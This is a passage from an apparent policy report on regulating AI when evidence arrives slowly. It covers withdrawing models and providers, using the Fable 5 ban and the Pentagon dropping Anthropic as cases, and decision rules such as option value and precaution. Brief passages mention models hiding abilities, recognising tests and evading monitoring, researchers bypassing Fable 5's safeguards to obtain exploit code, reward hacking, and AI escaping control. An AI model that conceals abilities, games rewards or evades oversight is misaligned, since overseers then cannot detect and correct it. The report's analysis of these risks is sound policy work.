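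Researchers are keeping up with whether AI models are dangerous when users attempt cyberattacks, but falling behind on how dangerous they are. Casper and Mindermann report that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. AISI's estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities grow became outdated within months. A regulator has enough evidence to restrict access to the strongest models, but a precise forecast of their abilities would probably be wrong by the time a rule took effect.

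In biology the gap is probably not narrowing. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments with people, which AI can do little to speed up because cells take time to grow. By the time the results of the trial with novices appeared, the models it had tested were already out of date. Casper and Mindermann report that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Whether this knowledge helps a beginner succeed in the laboratory is much less certain for current models than for those of mid-2025.

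Knowledge can keep pace when products change slowly and a regulator can refuse them, as with narrow medical software. Rost reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. None of these devices uses generative AI. Reviewers can still assess the performance of most of them, partly because most use fixed algorithms.

Progress is most uncertain for models that hide their abilities or aims. Interpretability has improved, and researchers have caught models recognising tests without saying so. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. The gap may well be widening here, but known incidents cannot settle the question because they would not include successful concealment.

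## How hard AI already is to change or withdraw

Slow learning would matter less if governments could still restrict AI easily once they knew about a harm. In the calculation about expiring knowledge, control became too difficult after 12 months, but the real deadline depends on what a government wants to withdraw. Suppose a hospital uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise patients' records. If it had to give up the newest version, it could probably switch to an older one within hours. Giving up all of Anthropic's products would mean signing a new contract and testing another company's model. Giving up AI altogether would mean finding people to write the summaries.

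A single model, a single provider and reliance on AI as such can therefore each become entrenched, and the evidence is different for each.

### Collingridge's indicators applied to AI

The first four rows of the table are Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology, as listed by Genus and Stirling. The last two, user dependence and political weight, cover the habits and interests that develop around such a technology.

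| Indicator | One model | One provider | AI as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Developers bring out a successor within months | The US military took about seven months to replace Anthropic | Large data centres can take years to plan and build |
| Unit size | One of several similar products | A few companies supply the leading models | The largest site uses nearly 1,000 megawatts |
| Capital intensity | Hundreds of millions of dollars to develop | The customer's spending on integration | About $725 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |
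| Specialised infrastructure | Needs much the same data centres as its rivals | Links to the customer's own software | Chips, buildings and power supplies |
| User dependence | Some users object, most switch | High where a larger system includes the provider's model | High for some users, shallow for most firms |
| Political weight | Low | Depends on the provider's relations with the government | High |

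Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 77 percent more than in 2025. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. In September, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

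This spending ties companies to AI in general much more than to any particular model. If a government bans one model, a data centre keeps most of its value because its owner can run another. It would lose much of its value if governments restricted AI across the economy, so its owners have a strong reason to oppose such limits. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a nuclear reactor runs for decades. Companies must therefore regularly decide whether to reinvest, and each decision gives governments another chance to limit growth.

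Governments can also act before companies build data centres, the stage at which Collingridge expected control to be easiest. Texas, for example, has paused approvals for data centres. A pause like this can slow the growth of computing power in one place, but existing sites keep running, and a company that doesn't want to wait may build in another state. It also doesn't withdraw AI that people already use.

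### Withdrawing a single model

In June 2026 the US government had a leading model taken off the market within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

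Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern and applied to foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

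Anthropic objected that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the danger as small.

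The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's other models had stayed available throughout. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to provide staff to work alongside government testers.

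The ban was short, but it changed the product and gave the government more insight into later models. It caused little disruption partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be harder. The ban would also have been less disruptive if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, because it could have kept serving Americans.

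Restricting a model before release should be even easier. ABC News reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time at the administration's request. In June President Trump also signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

Companies withdraw models far more often than governments do. Three of the four models in Facchini's bias audit had been retired or withdrawn from the original access route within a year. Users sometimes resist these withdrawals. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, so users' attachment delayed its retirement by about six months,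 even though a newer model could do the same work.

### Replacing a provider

The US Department of War, until recently the Department of Defense, has tried to remove a provider whose model was already part of its work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Persuasion that the department and Anthropic signed a contract for classified work in June 2024. The contract restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and kill targets without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and kept those limits, but that autumn Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, decided they were too strict.

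Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. A senior official warned in February 2026 that cutting off the company would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, with a six-month phase-out for those already using Claude, according to ExecutiveGov.

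Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but reworking everything that people had built around Claude was harder. Pentagon users thought this could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

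In the end it took about seven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. The department later confirmed to MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The replacements include models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights are public, according to an interview with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations.

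Accounts of the change conflict. Michael said that Maven had moved to other models months before September. But *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, cites several people familiar with the work who said the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran until the week before it announced the end of that use. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy.

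The Pentagon missed its own deadline by about a month, and the BBC could not establish why. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former Pentagon official, believes Claude was hard to remove because it was so deeply integrated into Maven. The war is another possible reason, since commanders would not want to change an intelligence system during one.

Still, seven months is much less than 18. A determined government with several alternative suppliers can replace a provider, though not quickly enough for an emergency. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead among AI models would have changed about four times in those seven months. Michael said that depending on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind. The Pentagon adopted Collingridge's advice to keep options open only after a crisis, but it now has several suppliers, so the next replacement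 should be faster.

Anthropic sued over the designation in two courts. In August a California judge ruled that one version was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference largely to wording. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a system, whereas the law in the Washington case refers to "any person".

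The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government did not have to show that the company had acted maliciously. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The exclusion has held so far, although Trump met Anthropic's chief executive twice shortly before the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

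The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in its Anthropic decision could make it easier for the Pentagon to remove other AI providers, because every developer trains its models and most can update them. Contractors may have to find every use of Claude in their government work, report it and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. CCIA, an industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

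But the government used this power against a company that insisted on safeguards. So although the case is good evidence that a government can remove a provider, it is poor evidence that one would do so to protect the public from a dangerous product.

Large private customers can also change provider. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* reports, citing The Information, that executives at Meta and Microsoft have told staff to use less Claude and more of the companies' own tools, to cut costs of billions of dollars a year. Both companies have in-house alternatives, which a hospital or a small bank lacks.

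Switching providers does little about faults that competitors share, such as reward hacking or the bias Facchini found. A government worried about such a fault would have to restrict many providers at once, and customers would have no other provider to switch to.

### Reliance on AI as such

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, some of its staff were relying on AI more. One official told Vincent that team members must run work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another pays for Claude privately and does work at home in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the military's own platform, which cannot yet build AI agents or work inside an email inbox.

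Sankar's figures suggest much deeper reliance. He says planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. Without AI the military would need those 50 planners back, and they might have moved to other jobs. Sankar sells the system, so his figures are probably close to the best case.

Heavy reliance on AI can also lead people to respond to a failure by adding more AI. Bloomberg reported that military staff had relied too much on Maven's AI before an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 123 children. Sankar disputes this account and thinks human error is likely. According to Clubic, Palantir says it has added AI agents to check a step in the process that the company does not run.

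About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but nobody knows how much they would lose if it disappeared. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half would use it in a little under five years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both cited the Bureau's question in August 2026.

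McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits has stayed at 37 percent. An International Labour Organization estimate, cited in a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, is another reason to think that reliance is still shallow. It puts only 3.3 percent of the world's jobs in the group most exposed to generative AI. These figures fit the argument that consequential uses spread slowly, although a company can depend on AI without profiting from it.

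Reliance on AI could deepen without any rise in adoption. For example, an office might have to process 1,000 insurance claims a week. Each of its 100 staff can process 10 claims without AI, 12 with an older model and 12.5 with the newest one. The table shows how many claims the office can process before and after it cuts its staff to 80.

| Staff | With the newest model | With an older model | Without AI |
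|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 960 | 800 |

Before the cuts, the office could lose all AI and still process every claim. Afterwards, losing the newest model would leave 40 claims unprocessed each week, which overtime could cover. Losing all AI would leave 200 unprocessed, and the office would have to hire and train 20 people. A survey of adoption would give the same result before and after the cuts. McKinsey's flat profit figure suggests that many companies have not yet reorganised in this way, but they may do so quickly once AI agents become reliable.

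The companies that would have to correct a dangerous model are among the heaviest users of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it does not show how quickly its engineers could work without AI. If Anthropic had to stop using its best model because of a serious fault, it would lose some of the labour it needed to find and repair the fault. It could fall back on an older model, unless that model had the same fault. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack similarly relied on one of the models involved.

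### Political entrenchment

The European Union postponed its main rules for AI before most of them took effect. The AI Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. A new law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

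The postponement is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it looks. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, and rules are of little use if companies don't know how to follow them. The same law bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026. The EU tightened its rules where the harm is plain and delayed them where the evidence and standards are less developed. A second postponement, after the standards were ready, would be much stronger evidence that the EU had become unable to act.

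The Trump administration openly refuses to restrict AI as a whole, though it is willing to act against individual models or companies. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI while leading executives were urging caution. In the same year, his administration had Fable 5 taken off the market and removed Anthropic from the military's systems.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge argued that competition between firms or countries restricts the options people consider. Once everyone takes a technology to be the future, he thought, they compete to perfect it and stop looking for alternatives. The column in The Irish Times similarly predicts that AI will be hard to regulate because of fierce competition among businesses and between the United States and China. Developers have paused some of their own training and releases, but a company that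 stops alone risks losing customers to those that continue.

AI may become politically hard to restrict before the economy depends on it, because people who have invested in a technology's future have as much reason to oppose limits on it as people who already rely on it. Only 22 percent of American firms use AI, but investors have already committed huge sums in the expectation that many more will. Cars had no comparable investment behind them in 1908.

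American states are still imposing duties on the AI industry, however, even if Congress and the president prefer not to. California's law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. These laws regulate how developers behave and do not take products off the market, so they cost much less than a withdrawal would.

### What is still cheap to control

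A government can still delay a new model, or withdraw one that a company runs on its own servers, with little disruption as long as customers have a similar model to use instead. It can replace a provider within months if it has the legal power and other suppliers are available. It may also be able to limit new data centres before construction starts. These measures help little against a danger that all leading models share.

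Restricting AI across the economy would already be very difficult politically. Software companies, AI developers and parts of the military would probably be hit hardest, while most other firms could still manage. No government has tried it, so estimates of the disruption are uncertain. Models with public weights cannot be recalled. Customers who run such models themselves can replace them freely, as Sankar points out, but a regulator cannot switch them off by giving an order to one company.

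Adoption surveys are a poor guide to when AI becomes harder to control, because they count a firm that uses it to write advertising slogans the same as one that could not pay its staff without it.

- Withdrawal drills. A hospital, bank or power company would switch off its AI systems for a day and record how much of its normal work it completed. In the insurance example, the result would be 100 percent before the staff cuts and 80 percent after them.
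- Replacement times. The Pentagon's seven months is a single observation. If other organisations recorded how long they took to change provider, regulators could see whether the time was rising.
- Tested alternatives. Regulators could count the essential services that have run their work on a second provider's model, which is more demanding than having a contract with one.
- Staff who can still do the work. A company that keeps the same number of employees may still lose the skills it needs if new recruits never learn to work without AI.
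- The fate of rules. Researchers could track how often governments postpone or weaken limits on AI between adopting them and enforcing them, and whether the reason was technical or political.

The drills would need to begin soon, because without early results nobody could tell whether later ones were getting worse. They would also have to test the loss of one provider separately from the loss of all of them. Suppose a bank could complete 98 percent of its work without its main provider but only 60 percent without any AI. A regulator could safely order that provider's model off the market, but would have to give the bank a long time to prepare before restricting AI generally. If the 98 percent figure also began to fall, withdrawing even one provider's model would be getting more disruptive.

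## How to decide when the evidence will not arrive

Withdrawal drills would show what a country would lose by giving up AI, but a government must also decide how far to let AI spread before it knows whether the danger is real. Several established rules for choosing under uncertainty lead to different choices depending on how likely and how large the harm is, and whether anyone will learn more in time.

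### A choice over two periods

In this invented example, a government can allow full use of a new kind of AI, or limited use that it can reverse. If the AI is benign, full use yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, full use loses 100 units in total. Limited use yields 4 units per period and does no harm either way. The government estimates a 10 percent chance that the AI is harmful.

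| Choice for both periods | AI is benign (90%) | AI is harmful (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 20 | −100 |
| Limited use | 8 | 8 |

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Full use has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, the same as limited use, so a government that decides by expected value has no reason to prefer either. This method suits decisions that people make many times, because their gains and losses average out. It is harder to defend when one possible result is a disaster that a society might not survive, because there would be no later gains to make up for it.

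Under *maximin*, a government compares the worst result of each choice and picks the least bad. Here it would choose limited use, because 8 is better than −100. Maximin is attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities, because it doesn't need them, but it can lead to excessive caution. If harmful AI caused a loss of only 2 units instead of 100, and the chance of harm were one in a million, a government using maximin would still choose limited use and give up an almost certain extra 12 units.

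*Minimax regret* also works without probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, given the truth. Limited use causes a regret of 12 if AI is benign, and full use causes a regret of 108 if it is harmful, so a government that minimizes its largest possible regret chooses limited use. If the loss were only 2, the largest regret from full use would be 10, and the government would choose full use. Minimax regret therefore counts lost benefits, which maximin ignores.

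### What learning is worth

None of these calculations includes the chance that the government will learn more between the two periods. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a choice is irreversible, someone who expects to learn more later has a reason to keep the choice open now, even if they don't mind risk. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*.

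Let *q* be the chance that the government learns the truth before the second period. It starts with limited use, and continues it if it learns nothing. If it learns that AI is benign, it switches to full use and earns 10. If it learns that AI is harmful, it withdraws AI completely and earns nothing. Learning raises the expected value of the second period from 4 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so limited use first is worth 8 + 5*q*. (Continuing limited use after bad news would raise the 5 to 5.4.)

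| Chance of harm | Full use now | Limited use first, *q* = 0 | Limited use first, *q* = 0.5 | Limited use first, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 8 | 10.75 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 10.5 | 13 |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

In this example, the prospect of learning the truth changes the decision only if the chance of harm is between about 5.5 and 10 percent. At 5 percent, full use is better even if the government is certain to learn the truth. At 10 percent, any chance of learning it makes limited use better. At 20 percent, limited use is better by at least 12 units whether or not the government learns anything.

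If *q* is zero, the value of learning is also zero. The government can't defend limited use as a temporary measure either, because no new evidence will arrive to end it. The case for reversible use then depends on the size of the possible loss. The next table shows how large that loss must be before limited use has a higher expected value than full use.

| Chance of harm | Loss above which limited use is better, if nobody learns anything |
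|---|---|
| 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 220 |
| 1% | 1,180 |

At a 1 percent chance, the loss has to be 59 times everything that full use could earn. A government could reasonably believe that an engineered pandemic would cause a loss that large, but not that a wave of spam would.

The example also assumes that the whole loss becomes unavoidable once full use begins. Suppose instead that half of the loss falls in each period, and that a government that learned the truth could withdraw AI in time to avoid the second half. With a 10 percent chance of harm, full use now would also be worth 8 + 5*q*, so starting with limited use would have no advantage. The advantage of limited use therefore depends on how much of the loss a late withdrawal could still prevent. Withdrawal may prevent most of the loss from a fault in one company's model, which a government can take off the market within hours,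 but it may prevent very little of the loss from a model whose weights have been published.

A government can also benefit from imperfect evidence. In the second period, full use is better than limited use if the chance of harm is below about 5.5 percent, so the government needs only enough evidence to lower its estimate from 10 percent to below that level. If a test caught 70 percent of harmful systems and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones, a pass would cut the chance of harm to 3.4 percent. If the systems recognised the test half the time and it caught only 35 percent of harmful ones, a pass would leave the chance at 7.1 percent. The government would then continue limited use whatever the result, so the test would not help it decide.

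### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers rarely calculate like this. When evidence is thin, many appeal to the precautionary principle, which has at least twenty definitions. The best-known wording, in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments facing such threats may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording removes one excuse for delay but doesn't oblige anyone to act on a given level of evidence. In the example, a government could choose either full or limited use without breaking it.

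Stronger versions of the precautionary principle do dictate a choice. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes one under which governments should prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause damage. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Testers cannot prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, so applying this version strictly to frontier models would amount to an indefinite ban.

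The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle and rejects the strong ones. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls it sensible to let governments regulate before there is conclusive proof of harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he writes that the strong version leads "in no direction at all" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He thinks people find the strong version helpful mainly because they look at one risk and neglect the probability of others.

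The example shows why his objection matters. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 100 units and that only full use of AI could prevent. Limited use is then worth 8 − 5 = 3 if nobody learns anything, while full use is worth 8. A government that counted only the harm AI might cause would make the wrong choice.

But the objection is strongest against a principle that covers every risk at once. In a law review article, Sachs (2011) defends the strong version with the example of American chemical regulation. He thinks this system protects people too little and that the strong version offers practical guidance for it. Lawmakers can avoid paralysis by choosing a class of products and a type of harm, and placing the burden of proof on the producer for that harm alone. They still have to compare risks when they choose the class, so the strong version does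 not replace the calculation. Sunstein himself accepts that catastrophic risks may justify a special form of precaution.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He wanted risk management "rooted in science and fact". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if lawmakers demand too much evidence, they will neglect some risks and find it harder to learn about them.

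The available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

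Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They compare the letter about California's SB 1047 with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which urged no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and with a scientist's 1990 argument against climate measures. The three are hard to tell apart, which shows how easily people can misuse a call for more evidence, but the bill's opponents could still be right about the evidence. A better sign of good faith is whether people who ask for more evidence also support rules that would produce it.

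Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor understanding of a risk may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, from registering models to reporting incidents.

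Among others, they criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors, who argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues call its proposed milestones too vague to act on. By their count, five of the seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

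The two sides have since come closer. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers and monitor harm after release. Such measures raise *q*, the chance of learning the truth in time. With a 10 percent chance of harm, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 1.5 units to a government that starts with limited use.

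Evidence does not help a government that has already allowed full use and can no longer avoid the loss. For irreversible harms, then, rules that produce evidence need to be paired with some limit on use. Casper and colleagues concede too much when they accept ignorance as a reason to postpone substantive rules, though their concession is reasonable for harms such as biased hiring software, which a government can stop after the first cases.

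Scientific consensus takes even longer to arrive than evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) acknowledges that both often emerge slowly and argues that researchers should pursue them aggressively. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise the search for consensus on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, whereas the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks.

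The IPCC's way of handling disagreement may be more useful to AI policy than its timetable. Its authors discuss the evidence until they agree, without voting, and where they cannot agree they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. A government can use the tables above with a range of probabilities, even if scientists disagree. If experts put the chance of harm between 12 and 30 percent, limited use would have the higher expected value throughout that range, and the government could act before the experts settled on a figure.

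Bommasani's group also recommends *if-then* rules, which set out in advance what a government will do if a certain kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on the response. But if a model hides the ability that should trigger the rule, the government won't respond, and whatever it allowed at the start will continue. The starting rule therefore matters most when people expect to learn little.

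### Restricting first or building capacity first

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that where waiting for better knowledge could bring serious harm, governments must be willing to impose controls before they know the right ones, and to err on the side of too much control. They might have to step in early in a technology's development, limit some lines of research or ban certain uses in advance. His example is the gene-editing kit, which anyone could buy for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists can design microbes at home, the only broad options he sees are to intervene earlier in research or to hope for the best.

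Parson also wants risk assessors to take more speculative dangers seriously, by asking how people might want to use a new ability and stating how uncertain the answer is. Technical agencies would decide which technologies and uses the rules cover, then tighten or loosen the rules as knowledge improved. He admits that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts and make regulators harder to hold to account. The proposal would also break with the usual presumption that research may proceed unless there is a strong case against it.

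One argument for starting on the strict side comes from fisheries. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that people overexploit natural resources because political pressure leads officials to settle uncertainties in favour of a larger catch. If the same happens with AI, a government that aims for exactly the right level of control will usually end up with too little.

Parson's approach also depends on learning, because an agency needs a reason to loosen a rule. Kolt and colleagues examined four AI governance frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that their mechanisms for adaptation do not specify what information would prompt a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one. Kolt and colleagues do not necessarily consider this a defect, since nobody can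 write a rule for every contingency. But a restriction with no stated conditions for ending it could easily become permanent if evidence is slow to arrive.

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build the ability to regulate it well later. They base this advice on four assumptions: there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, a technology with military uses on that scale will need some government oversight, and the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

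The strategy is "radical" because its proponents would have governments spend almost unlimited money on it. Governments would hire more AI experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve of industry specialists to call on in an emergency. They would also test models, help companies protect model weights from theft, and collect information from developers. The proponents think even Britain spends far too little, although its AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. They opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, because it would have removed options without replacing them with any federal law. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

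Most of this would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, and Parson's agencies would need the same expertise. Radical optionality is also easier to enact. Bullock (2026) presents it as a better approach than either industry self-regulation or the precautionary principle. However, it does little to preserve society's ability to do without AI, even though it preserves the government's ability to act. While an agency recruits experts, companies may cut the staff who could replace AI, and developers may publish model weights that nobody can recall. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary if grave dangers begin to appear. But if the first sign of danger is the disaster itself, even a well-prepared agency will be too late to prevent it.

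The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the harm. Building capacity first is enough if evidence will probably come and withdrawal will still work when it does. If neither is likely and the possible loss is large enough, Parson's approach is better, and it can be combined with capacity building.

### Early rules that outlast their reasons

Winter and Bullock object to early restrictions mainly because governments have a very poor record of predicting how technology will develop. They add that governments may find it hard to change an approach once they have committed to it. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final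 training run of its base model had reportedly cost less than $6 million. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. An agency could have updated it much faster, though Winter and Bullock concede that agencies are less accountable to voters.

In the example, learning has no value if nobody can change the rule. If the government has only a 50 percent chance of being able to change course after it learns the truth, the value of starting with limited use falls from 8 + 5*q* to 8 + 2.5*q*. Rigid rules therefore lose the most value when governments expect to learn a lot. If *q* is zero, rigidity makes no difference in this calculation because nobody would have discovered a reason to change the rule.

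Recent experience suggests that restrictions on AI are not always hard to undo. The American government lifted its ban on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before the first of them were due to apply. In January 2025, President Biden's successor revoked his executive order requiring AI companies to report to the government. Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to abolish for reasons unrelated to evidence. A law could require regular review and name the findings that would end a restriction, which would reduce the risk of keeping a useless rule without leaving the whole decision to the next government.

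### Small probabilities of very large losses

The case for restriction without learning depends on the size of the loss, and someone can always imagine a larger one. In the example, a loss of 12 million units would justify limited use even if the chance of harm were one in a million. If the loss is infinite, as some people describe human extinction, any probability above zero is enough, so the calculation would justify restricting almost anything.

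Winter and Bullock consider this argument sound in theory but doubt that governments can use it to decide what to do about AI. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue the research. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be just as vast. Yet they use similar reasoning when they say that a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to powerful AI would justify the cost of a policy a thousand times over. Their case is easier to defend because the probability isn't tiny and the cost is only money, but both arguments depend mainly on the size of the stakes.

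Governments can guard against this without ignoring catastrophes. They can require claims of catastrophe to describe a mechanism and give some evidence for each step, and ask for the same support for claims of enormous benefits. They can also check whether the decision would change if the estimated probability were half or twice as large. In the example, halving it from 10 to 5 percent makes full use the better choice, so a government that was unsure of its estimate should not claim that the calculation settled the decision.

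The objection weakens the case for restriction more for some dangers than for others. The case for restricting AI to prevent cyberattacks does not depend on a tiny probability, because models have already completed whole simulated attacks and broken into real companies. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI permanently escaping human control, and estimates of that risk rest largely on arguments about systems that do not yet exist. A government that restricts AI to prevent such an escape should say how likely it thinks that outcome is and how much it is prepared to give up to avoid it, so that people who disagree can dispute the figures.

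## Rules that make developers produce evidence

Governments can require developers to collect evidence about AI, hand it over or let outsiders look for it. Developers can also accept similar duties by contract. How much these duties raise the chance of learning about a danger in time depends on when each one produces evidence and whether anyone has a method for obtaining it.

| Tool | What it can bring out | When the information arrives |
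|---|---|---|
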